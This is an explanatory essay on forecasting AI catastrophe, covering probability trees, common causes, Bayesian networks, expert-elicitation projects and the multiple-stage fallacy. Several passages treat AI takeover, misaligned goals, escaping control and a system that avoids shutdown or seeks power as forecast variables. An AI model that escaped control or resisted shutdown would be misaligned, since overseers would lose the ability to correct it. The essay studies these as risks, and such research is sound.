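# Reasoning about AI futures by scenario and by probability: grouping outcomes and testing whether a forecast rests on a few cases

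## Probabilities, scenarios and clusters of outcomes

There are two broad ways to forecast where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead. A forecaster can split the future into separate events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates into a single probability, or describe whole futures, group similar ones and estimate how likely each group is. Done carefully, both methods should give the same answer. In practice the answers often differ, usually because the separate events share causes and the forecaster ignored this when combining the estimates.

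Suppose that Ruth and Omar both see a 30% chance that the first very capable AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, known as a failure of alignment. Both also see a 30% chance that oversight will fail, meaning the testing, monitoring and shutdown procedures that ought to catch such a system. They agree that a catastrophe requires both failures. Ruth treats the two as unrelated, so she multiplies 30% by 30% and gets 9%. Omar thinks that if alignment fails, the most likely reason is that developers were racing one another, and that developers in a race skimp on oversight too. He therefore sees a 70% chance that oversight will fail if alignment does, and 70% of 30% is 21%. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe is more than twice hers, and comparing their original two estimates would not show why, because they are the same.

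Each of the two questions is a *node*, which is a question in a model whose answer may depend on earlier answers. Omar's 70% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event assuming another has happened. An *outcome* is one complete way the future could go, at the level of detail the model uses. Two yes-or-no nodes give four outcomes, and the disagreement shows in the *joint distribution*, which is the set of probabilities for all four.

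| Outcome | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and oversight both fail | 9% | 21% |
| Only alignment fails | 21% | 9% |
| Only oversight fails | 21% | 9% |
| Neither fails | 49% | 61% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 30%, the agreed chance that alignment fails. Omar gives more probability than Ruth both to catastrophe and to nothing going wrong, because he thinks the failures tend to occur together or not at all.

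The four rows form a *partition*, a division of all outcomes into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so each column adds up to 100%. Someone who cares mostly about how bad things get might merge the two middle rows into one case, "one safeguard held", to which Ruth gives 42% and Omar 18%. This merged case is a *cluster*, a group of outcomes that an analyst treats as one case because they share causes or consequences. A *scenario*, by contrast, is a connected account of how several nodes turn out, and why. Omar's remark about racing developers is the start of one. The table contains no scenarios, and quite different chains of events could end in the same row.

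The number of outcomes grows quickly as nodes are added. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates scenarios about wars among six countries. Six countries make fifteen pairs, and each pair is either at war or not, which already gives 32,768 combinations. Nobody can weigh that many one at a time, so some grouping is unavoidable.

### Independent and mutually exclusive

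Ruth assumed that the failures were independent. Two events are *independent* when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. They are *mutually exclusive* when they cannot both happen. People often confuse the two, perhaps because "separate" can mean either, but mutually exclusive events are highly dependent. If a failure of alignment ruled out a failure of oversight, learning of the first would lower the probability of the second from 30% to zero. Two events can be both independent and mutually exclusive only if at least one of them had no chance of happening.

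The chance that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities. Exclusive events can't both happen, and the chance of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. If each failure has a 30% chance, exclusive failures give a 60% chance of at least one failure and no chance of both. Independent failures give 51% and 9%, and Omar's figures give 39% and 21%. If the two failures always occurred together, both numbers would be 30%. The separate estimates alone are therefore consistent with any risk of catastrophe from zero to 30%.

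The confusion does the most damage after a forecaster has divided the future into cases. The cases exclude each other by construction, but the same causes can drive several of them, which is easy to miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might end or permanently cripple human civilization, notes that its branches stay disjoint (mutually exclusive) even when the mechanisms behind them interact. In the example, "both fail" and "only oversight fails" cannot both come true, yet a race among developers affects how likely each one is. Omar's calculation multiplies the probability of one event by the conditional probability of the next, so it does not require the events to be independent.

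### What "p(doom)" asks for

Much public argument about AI risk centers on "P(doom)", a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the collapse of civilization as the usual meanings of "doom". These events have different probabilities, and there is no standard method for calculating any of them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a probability of catastrophe is meaningful only if whoever gives it specifies the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure.

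The definition of an event can affect its probability more than any fact about the technology. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) illustrates this with ordinary harms. The probability that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny, but the probability that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and time. In an invented example, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per interaction becomes about a 63% chance of at least one harm over a million independent interactions.

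Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped create the technique of training language models on human feedback, shows what can happen to a set of estimates on its way into a list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list from Wikipedia, describes it as covering the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, and gives Christiano's figure as 50%. Christiano's own guesses from 2023 were several:

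- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that those systems build;
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover;
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future, by whatever route, within the same ten years.

The 46% is nearest to the listed 50%, but the 11% best matches the list's description. The numbers can't be added together, because a takeover that kills most people counts under all three headings. Christiano also warned that they were best guesses that shifted from day to day, and that they already allowed for people trying to prevent the worst. He said the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. A bare "p(doom)" omits that condition, which anyone deciding whether to make the effort would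 want to know.

Comparisons between people have the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, reports that users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. It also reports estimates of roughly 10 to 25% from the heads of leading AI companies. Some of that gap is surely disagreement about AI, but some may come from the question, because near-extinction by a fixed date is a narrower event than "doom". A single number also leaves out the reasons behind it. The same paper describes two camps of experts: those who see AI as a controllable tool and give low figures, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. An average of the two would be hard to interpret for a reader who didn't know about the camps.

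### Scenario planning and scored forecasting

The practice of describing futures by their causes began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn, a military strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014). Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some of them desirable. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), he wrote that a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Plausible is weaker than probable here, since scenario planners conventionally call a scenario plausible if it can happen and treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues. *Scenario Planning for Strategic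 Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also credits the French government and the US military as early users, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell with bringing the method into business in the 1970s.

Pierre Wack, an economist, took on this work at Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) first describes a failure. His team in France built four scenarios by combining two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalize the oil market. Managers could not use them. Studying the forces behind the uncertainties did help, above all the interests of the oil-producing countries. No major exporter had both ample reserves and an ample ability to spend the revenue, so none had a strong motive to pump as much oil as the industrial world expected to burn. Several outcomes that had seemed possible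 were therefore close to impossible.

In September 1972 Wack's group showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. The A-family contained a disruption of the oil supply, timed for 1975, and three responses to it. The B-family assumed that enough oil would somehow be available. Wack's group judged the A-family more likely, and the disruption came in the fall of 1973. The reasoning about one B-family scenario came close to a probability calculation. Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces at once. With three independent provinces, the chance would be under 3%. Multiplying is more defensible here than it was for Ruth, since the geology of Africa has little to do with that of Alaska. Wack called this the "three-miracles" scenario because, besides these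 finds, it required producers to deplete their reserves willingly for consumers' benefit and the world never to need spare capacity.

Wack was describing his own success, but he also reported that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the scenarios in the following months. He came to think that the purpose of a scenario was to change how managers saw the world. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review also says that scenario planning of Shell's kind was never really about predicting the future.

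Kahn did publish technology forecasts in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener, and Muehlhauser (2016) checked some of them in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The other tradition, whose best-known figure is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, centers on this kind of checking. Forecasters put probabilities on questions with a clear answer and a closing date, and organizers score them once the answer is known. A common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared distance between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so claiming more confidence than one has tends to worsen one's score over many questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey from RAND, cite a tournament that a US intelligence research agency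 sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its records showed which people and methods did substantially better than the baselines.

Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting both use weighted clusters of outcomes. When Wack's group called the A-family the more likely one, it gave a rough weight to a group of futures that shared a cause. A forecaster who spreads 100% over a few broad cases does the same thing with figures. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe an IBM tool that scores chains of events by estimated likelihood and then clusters them into scenarios. Planners have long disagreed about whether to attach numbers to scenarios at all.

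### Both traditions in forecasts of AI

Sarma and colleagues review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The researchers do not present the survey as a systematic review, so it is a better guide to how people in the field reason than to who is right.

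Scoring is of limited use here because nobody can have a track record on an event that happens at most once, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In one tournament on existential risk, proven forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured argument. Forecasts can also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

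In its survey, the RAND team advises using forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". Defense planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the team recommends treating the arrival of AGI the same way. It also asks forecasters for conditional answers, because an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

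The survey's grouping of expert opinion largely resembles a set of clusters. It forms three archetypes from the answers to three questions: whether scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, how fast the technology will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve after reaching human level. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI first requires new ideas, and some expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, others in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology but expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later.

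These archetypes overlap, since an economic skeptic can share the maximalists' view of the technology. They also leave out a long stagnation, which the survey mentions but doesn't work through. It largely assumes that investment and progress continue. These problems matter little to someone testing a policy against several futures. But to get probabilities from the three archetypes, someone would first have to redraw them so that they don't overlap, add the stagnation case, and then estimate how likely each one is.

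## How conditional estimates combine into scenarios

The multiplication behind Omar's 21% works for any number of events. It is called the *chain rule*, and for three events A, B and C it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor is conditional on everything before it. The events can be taken in any order, though some orders are much easier to think about. If the events are independent, the rule reduces to Ruth's multiplication.

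A tree is a convenient way to lay out conditional estimates. Each node is a question, and each branch from it is a possible answer. At each node, the forecaster estimates the probability of each answer given the answers that led there. A path from the root to a tip answers every question once, so it is one outcome, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. If the forecaster also gives reasons for each estimate, the path is a scenario.

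Safety engineers have drawn such trees for decades. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that an event tree starts from an event such as a failed component and follows the possible consequences forward, while a fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The paper also cites a formula that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed for AI. It applies the chain rule to three nodes, multiplying the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone misuses it.

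The later factors are harder to estimate. To estimate the third, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first two events have happened, along with whatever caused them.

### Three nodes and a common cause

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if AI progress is fast, alignment fails, and institutions fail to correct the problem. A forecaster gives each of these a probability of 0.5. If the three are independent, each of the eight possible outcomes has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and one of them is the catastrophe.

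The three events might instead share a common cause, such as an intense race among developers. If there is a 0.5 chance of a race, and each event has a probability of 0.9 in a race and 0.1 without one, each event's overall probability is still 0.5. But the probability that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, in a race and 0.001 without one. The average of the two is 0.365, almost three times the probability if the events were independent.

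| Result | Independent nodes | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three events happen | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| Exactly two happen | 0.375 | 0.135 |
| Exactly one happens | 0.375 | 0.135 |
| None happens | 0.125 | 0.365 |

The chain rule gives the same answer without a separate term for the race, provided the conditional estimates are right. Fast progress has a probability of 0.5. If progress is fast, the probability of a race rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability that alignment fails is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If progress is fast and alignment fails, a race is almost certain, and the probability that institutions fail rises to 0.89. The product of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 is 0.365. The outcome in which progress is fast and alignment fails but institutions cope has a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.11, or 0.045. The six mixed outcomes of this kind have a combined probability of 0.27.

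The common cause has produced two clusters, one where everything goes wrong and one where nothing does, which together hold 73% of the probability. You can't see this from the three separate estimates, or from the expected number of bad events, which is 1.5 out of three in both columns. Someone who treated the nodes as independent would expect a mixed result three times out of four, when the real figure is about one in four. They would also miss that the most useful thing to find out is whether there will be a race. News that a race had started would double the probability of catastrophe to 73%, and news that there would be no race would cut it to 0.1%.

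A common cause can also make some nodes more likely and others less likely. Suppose that a race speeds up progress and harms alignment as before, but also alarms governments into strengthening institutions. Institutions now fail with probability 0.1 in a race and 0.9 without one. All three separate probabilities are still 0.5, but the probability of catastrophe is now 0.045. The forecaster therefore has to work out which way a common cause moves each node, as well as whether the nodes share one.

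### Bayesian networks

A full tree for ten yes-or-no questions requires 1,023 separate estimates, most of them for situations nobody has thought about. A *Bayesian network* records the same kind of dependence with fewer numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines it as a graphical model that represents the relationships among variables using probabilities. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node (the parent) to another means the second node's probability depends directly on the first. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values, and the arrows never form a loop.

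A network can need fewer estimates than a tree because each estimate is conditional only on the node's parents, rather than on everything earlier. The probability of a complete outcome is then the product, over all nodes, of P(node given its parents). The race example needs one number for the race and two for each of the three events, or seven in all, which is the same as a tree of the three events. With ten events that depend only on the race, the network needs 21 numbers, while a tree of the ten events needs 1,023.

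This saving depends on assumptions about which events are independent. Leaving out an arrow between "alignment fails" and "institutions fail" assumes that, once a forecaster knows whether there is a race, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. If captured regulators also weaken alignment work, that assumption is false and the network will give wrong answers. The saving also shrinks as a node gains parents, because a node with five yes-or-no parents needs a table of 32 rows.

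Software can update the probabilities in a network in either direction along its arrows. If the forecaster learns that progress is fast, the software raises the probability of a race to 0.9 and the probabilities of the other two failures to 0.82. Arrows often stand for causes, but an arrow can also mean only that news about one thing is evidence about another.

Few people have applied these networks to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* calls their use in AI risk management underexplored and says that a useful network would need many variables. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, finds that few methods still exist for assigning probabilities to AI risk scenarios, and that experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

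### MTAIR

The most ambitious attempt to map the whole structure is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). It builds on an earlier diagram of disputed questions by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, as well as a literature review and conversations with experts. The map covers what analogies such as human evolution imply about AI, the paths to machines that match people at most tasks, how suddenly their abilities might grow after that, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research could do about these risks, and how control could be lost. The team built the map in software that can take a probability at each node and compute the probabilities of the failures at the end.

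The team planned to get the numbers from experts, and its post *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains why that had to wait. In a field where people agree on the structure, a modeler can show experts a diagram, correct it, and then ask for probabilities, but AI safety experts dispute the terms themselves. Two people who give different dates for human-level AI may mean different things by it, and one of them may reject the concept. So the team began with a sorting exercise, in which a participant groups cards bearing terms from the field and explains why. When the post appeared, the team had tried its methods only internally.

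Discussing an estimate with an expert can reveal a missing arrow in the model, as one example in the post shows. If the team asks how fast hardware will progress, the expert might answer that it depends on economic growth, which in turn depends on whether earlier AI systems speed it up. To give a single figure, the expert would have to average over the cases where they do and where they don't. If the modeler instead adds a node for growth, the model links hardware progress to everything else that growth affects.

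MTAIR therefore shows where the dependencies might lie, but not how much they matter. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter that continues the project's work, the software demonstration included the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises. The demonstration presented his estimate alongside others based on broad outside comparisons.

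### A network with numbers in it

A forum essay by a specialist in modeling complex inference problems went further and filled in every table for one question: whether a misaligned artificial general intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. The network starts from five premises, with these probabilities by 2070:

- someone has a workable design for such a system, 65%;
- the computing power is available and affordable, 65%;
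- the people deploying the system cannot recognize its dangerous features, 50%;
- they do not understand the setting they are putting it into, 40%;
- that setting gives the system enough levers to cause a catastrophe, 20%.

From these, the network calculates the probability that the system has misaligned goals, that it can escape control, that it has enough power to do great harm, that people want to build and deploy it, and that they succeed in building it. The final node, catastrophe, depends on those five. The essay gives a 1.68% chance of catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and a 5.32% chance given that someone has built the system.

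The first two premises come from published estimates by Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Much of the rest is guesswork. The author, who disclaims any expertise in AI, marks which numbers follow from logic, which adapt earlier analyses and which are placeholders. To reflect this uncertainty, a program drew 10,000 sets of inputs for each year from ranges around the central guesses.

The essay does not isolate the effect of dependence, but its published tables are enough to calculate it. At the central guesses for 2070, the separate probabilities are about 44% for misaligned goals, 44% for escaping control, 13% for sufficient power, 32% for a successful build and 66% for the incentive. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives roughly a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Accounting for how they depend on each other gives about 1.6%, close to the essay's simulated figure.

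Most of the difference comes from the workable design. A system can't exist without one, so it can't have misaligned goals, escape or gain power. If there is a workable design, misaligned goals and escape each have a probability of 68%. The four conditions therefore tend to be met together, just as the three events in the race example tended to occur together.

If people can see that a system has misaligned goals and can escape control, the essay puts the chance that they still want to deploy it at 1%. This lowers the chance of an incentive to deploy from an average of 66% to about 40% in the dangerous cases. If it stayed at 66%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 2.4%. A reader who thinks competition would make people deploy a system they knew to be dangerous could start by changing the incentive estimates.

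The network lets readers find and replace the guesses behind its 1.68% estimate, but that estimate is not necessarily better than Carlsmith's original figure of about 5%. The difference comes at least as much from new guesses, such as the 20% for a vulnerable setting, as from the network's structure.

### Which nodes are worth including

Every extra node requires more estimates, so modelers have to choose which nodes to include. They usually consider how much each possible answer to a node's question would change the forecast of the final result, and how likely that answer is. A node adds little information on average if its event would transform the forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but would barely change the forecast.

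The *value of information* (VOI) combines the two considerations. One common version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an event is certain or impossible and highest when its probability is 50%. If U is the final result and C the candidate node, then

VOI = entropy of U now − average entropy of U after learning C

where the average weights each answer to C by its probability. For a probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p). Dividing the VOI by the entropy of U now gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes the same quantity as the gap between the joint distribution of C and U and the product of their separate probabilities. If the two are independent, the gap is zero and the node is useless as a predictor.

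Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues illustrate the scale with an example in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A worried participant puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25%. Some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. Although the estimate could fall a long way, the formula gives the question a share of only about 5%, because the more likely answer barely changes the estimate.

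The numbers in such an example have to satisfy the chain rule. Here 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% comes to 25%, as it should. Someone who estimates a 1% risk of extinction overall, a 10% chance of some disaster and a 20% risk of extinction if the disaster happens has made a mistake, since that route alone contributes 2%. Such errors are easy to make, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. A survey can ask the person to revise their estimates. Molly prefers to keep the inconsistent answers, on the grounds that a new event was informative if considering it changed someone's mind about the final result. Molly gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 10%, considers one related event and arrives at 13%.

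Nodes that are informative individually can provide much of the same information. In the race example, learning whether progress is fast removes about 32% of the uncertainty about whether institutions will fail. Learning whether alignment fails would remove just as much on its own, but only another 9% for someone who already knows about progress, because both are mostly evidence about the race. Molly notes that two questions can be nearly redundant for one person and separately important for another. One person may see two crises as tests of the same "institutional competence", while another has a separate view of each government's ability to cope. Molly suggests that such people forecast on each other's trees to learn whether they disagree about the numbers or about which things to group together.

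Sometimes no node can be dropped. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray et al., 2025) applies a related test to nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. The test compares the distribution of total risk before and after one factor is known. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

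Despite its name, VOI measures changes in belief, and a node can change beliefs a great deal without affecting any decision. VOI also depends on the probabilities that the person answering assigns, so no question is the most informative for everyone.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which every node is an event that makes the final result more or less likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran from May 2022 to October 2023. FRI tried to find good nodes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) who had thought hard about AI risk. Interviewees could learn how a conditional tree works in about ten minutes, which is one reason to prefer it to a full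 Bayesian network.

The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. In an interview of about an hour, each interviewee estimated the probability of this, then named events on a plausible path toward extinction, usually at three dates, and said how each event would change the estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming the previous one had occurred. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

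Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick judgments, along with others, to pick a shortlist for longer study. The same eight answered the whole shortlist, while eleven experts each answered part of it. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. The table shows the average share of each group's uncertainty that knowing the answers to some of the leading questions would remove.

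| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 1.4% | 0.2% |
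| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety efforts are weak | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, there is no aligned artificial general intelligence | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters learned most from events in which AI does visible harm, and the experts learned most from whether alignment had worked. In the last row, where 2070 arrives without an aligned system, the experts' estimate of the risk rises by half on average, while the superforecasters' falls by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned system as a sign that no general system existed at all.

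The researchers also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which do not choose questions for their relevance to extinction, but it shows that popularity is a poor guide to which nodes matter.

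The ranking within the table is much less reliable. No difference between questions in the same group and period was statistically significant, and some averages depended heavily on a single answer. One superforecaster put the chance of the 2030 restrictions on people's lives at 0.5%, and said that they would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By the chain rule, half of that person's total extinction risk lay in cases where this unlikely event happened. The shortlist may also have missed better questions. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the low scorers, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

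To build a real tree, the researchers needed estimates for combinations of events. In early 2024 seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of the first four events in the table, and the risk of extinction under each. On average, they put the risk at 10.7 times their overall estimate if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did. They gave a 2.82% chance that extinction-level pathogens would be feasible and AI would cause a million deaths, whether or not the other two events happened, and a 6.21% risk of extinction in that case. Multiplying these figures shows that a scenario with less than a 3% chance accounts for nearly a fifth of the total extinction risk.

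Their overall estimate had by then risen to 0.94%. Two of the seven had raised their figures substantially, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. In a group this small, that one increase adds almost half a percentage point to the average. The researchers could not tell whether the changes came from events in the intervening months or from the exercise of thinking through scenarios.

The experts never estimated combinations of events, so the diagram of their views is not a true tree. As *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces it, the risk of extinction starts at 17%, then rises to 31.6% if the 2030 restrictions happen and falls to 14.3% if they don't. Weighted by the experts' 37% chance of the restrictions, those two figures average about 21%, but if the estimates were consistent they would average 17%. The mismatch arose because the researchers applied average multipliers from a handful of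 respondents to the whole group's starting estimate.

A reader raised a different problem with the same diagram. A warning of this kind is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, so it does not obviously raise the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have thought this event hard to recover from. In its other project, which included many of the same experts, participants considered a series of warnings with heavy casualties or damage and lowered their estimates of the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

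### What 2030 can reveal about 2100

That other project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven AI experts who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, events whose outcome, usually by 2030, would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of catastrophe included both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

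The median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end among the worried participants, and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarize the other's arguments well.

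The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said that a demonstration would move them. The worried side would be somewhat reassured if there were no such finding after years of further progress. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI and many of the usual measures of its abilities did not look like strong cruxes, though they take up much of the public argument.

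Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worried. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried gave a median date of 2045, and the skeptics gave 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median was 40% among the worried and 30% among the skeptics. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is thus about timing, and events before 2030 can do little to settle whether a change takes decades or centuries.

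Forecasts also depended on more general attitudes. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Such an attitude can shift a person's estimates at many nodes at once. This may be why one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds.

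Several cruxes together might still settle more of the disagreement than the best one does. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it did not ask how the cruxes were correlated. A world in which METR finds signs of power-seeking, for example, is also more likely to be one in which AI can write and deploy AI systems by itself. If the cruxes mostly reflect one underlying fact, the second and third answers will add little to the first, but if they reflect different facts, a combination could move people much further than any single answer. The separate estimates don't show which is the case, so nobody knows how far the two groups would converge if they learned several of the answers together.

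## When multiplying steps gives the wrong answer

The chain rule gives the right answer if every conditional probability in it is right. Critics of stepwise forecasts say that people rarely get those probabilities right, and that their mistakes tend to make the answer too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages leading to an event, gives each a probability, multiplies them and concludes that the event is very unlikely.

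Small doubts about each step add up quickly. If each of six steps has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all six is 53%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 50% it is 1.6%. Someone who thinks an event is 90% likely would have to give each of the six steps more than 98% to match that view, and few people are comfortable giving six estimates that high.

### Six stages to a nomination

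In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* names as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of them. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%.

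Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate three faults. The most important is that people do not update enough on the earlier stages. To estimate the fifth stage, a forecaster has to imagine that Trump has already won four times and ask what sort of candidate could do that. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was still picturing the weak candidate he saw in August. This is consistent with a report in Fortune that Silver's team had compared Trump to weak earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann (Morris, 2016). Even people who know they should update on the earlier stages find it hard, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

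An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August there was a 20% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, who would have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would have a 40% chance. Seen from August, his chance at each stage is 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each win makes it more likely that he is the strong candidate, so his chances at the six stages, given the earlier wins, are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Their product is 11%, about seven times the result of multiplying six 50% chances. After four wins, his chance of getting through the last two stages is 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

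The second fault is leaving out other routes to the same result. Yudkowsky did not think this had much effect on Silver's estimate. However, Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never needed the sixth, and removing that 50% stage doubles the estimate.

The third fault is a preference for middling probabilities. The markets' figure in March implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting the delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market supporting them. Someone who refuses to assign probabilities this high can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to do so.

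Silver later agreed that the forecast was a mistake but explained it differently. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his review, in which he wrote that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He blamed the lack of a proper statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and added that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time. On this account, the main problem was that Silver ignored evidence, and the six stages only made a hunch look like a calculation. The two explanations are compatible, because raising the average probability per stage from 50% to about 70% is enough to reach the range Silver later endorsed, and attention to the polls might have raised it that much.

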